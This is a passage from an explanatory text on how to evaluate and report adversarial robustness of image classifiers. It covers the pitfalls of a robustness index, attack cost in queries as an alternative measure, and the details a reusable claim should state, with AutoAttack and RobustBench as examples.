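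Ranking models by the index can change even which one comes first. Under ℓ∞ limits on CIFAR-10, the model with the highest index, 87.7%, is not the best at 8/255, where two others score 1.3 points higher. Under the other three kinds of limit, the same model ranks between 13th and 16th of 20. The two models in the ℓ2 example differ by 12 points at the standard size, but their indexes are almost equal, at 59.5% and 60.4%.

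Unlike robust accuracy, the index may be either too high or too low, because attacks overstate both of the areas in its ratio. Under an ℓ0 limit, which restricts how many pixels may change, one model's index rose from 60.8% to 64.6% when the attacks received more queries, because the stronger attacks lowered the frontier more than the model's own curve. Adding another defence to the pool can also lower every existing index, and would do so unfairly if that defence masks its gradients.

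An average over all sizes of change also does not show at which sizes a model is strong. A user who expects only small changes may prefer a model with a lower index.

### Attack cost as an alternative measure

Another way to compare defences is by how much effort a successful attack takes. This suits language models well, since many would eventually fail under unlimited tries and differ mainly in how many attempts an attacker needs.

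The running time of a fixed suite is not a useful substitute, because it largely duplicates the score. AutoAttack stops attacking an image once it succeeds, so robust models take longer to test. In Scionis and colleagues' ℓ∞ results, running time rises almost linearly with the robustness score.

| Robust accuracy under AutoAttack | Queries per picture |
|---|---|
| 0.0% | 192 |
| 32.2% | 3,244 |
| 51.0% | 5,074 |
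| 67.8% | 6,691 |

Each extra point of robust accuracy adds about 96 queries. A more informative figure would be the number of queries the most efficient known attack needs to break a given share of the pictures.

New attacks can outdate this figure, just as they outdate accuracy. The effort required by the easiest known attack is an upper bound on the effort required by the easiest possible one, so new attacks can only lower it, sometimes abruptly, as DAWA did for the dummy-class defence. That effort includes both inventing the attack and the computation needed to run it. Once someone has published the attack, later attackers need only the computation.

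Testers can still save queries when they compare models. Scionis and colleagues suggest first running the version of their suite that uses the fewest queries on a new defence. If its curve already lies below that of an established defence under the full suite, they reject the new one, since further queries could only lower its curve. In their example, this saves two-thirds of the query budget. The rule shows which defence would rank higher under the full suite, but not which is more robust, because the established defence's curve is also only an upper bound.

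### What a reusable claim should state

A later reader can use a robustness score only if it comes with enough detail to repeat the test and replace the result. The middle column gives these details for Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network.

| Detail | Example | Why it matters later |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Full access to the model; each colour value may change by up to 8 levels; any wrong label counts | Scores under other limits answer a different question |
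| Test pictures | All 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures | Small samples have wide margins of error |
| Attack and version | AutoAttack, standard version | Two programs with the same name can differ greatly in strength |
| Budget | 100 steps per gradient run; 5,000 queries for Square Attack | A longer search may find more failures |
| Date | RobustBench list, April 2026 | Readers can look for newer attacks |
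| Best-known accuracy | 44.04% | It replaces every higher score |
| Certified accuracy | None listed | It gives the lower end of the range |
| Clean accuracy | 87.14% | It shows what the robustness costs |
| Trained model | Public | Others can attack the same network |

A comparison should also state small departures from the common threat model. Seven CIFAR-10 entries on RobustBench use a limit of 0.031, which is about 7.9 levels instead of 8. Their scores are a little too high for 8 levels, but they are still valid upper bounds because raising the limit can only lower them.

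*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* reports clean, attacked and certified accuracy side by side. For its AD-CERT model at 8/255, certified accuracy is less than one point below attacked accuracy, so stronger attacks can't lower the score by more than that. Large networks usually have no certified figure, and writing "none" is more useful than leaving a blank.

Bunzel adds that a robust model's clean accuracy (its accuracy on unaltered pictures) is more informative when compared with that of an ordinary network of the same design. Across 41 robust CIFAR-10 models with an exact match, clean accuracy was on average 7.9 percentage points lower than in the ordinary version.

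The trained model is the hardest item to replace later, because retraining from a written description produces a different network, and an attack on that network gives no valid bound for the original. If designers release the model and its code, anyone can run newer attacks on it. RobustBench asks for such outside attacks, especially on models for which AutoAttack's score may be too high. A record of attacks that failed to lower a score, with their methods and budgets, would also show how much testing that score has had.
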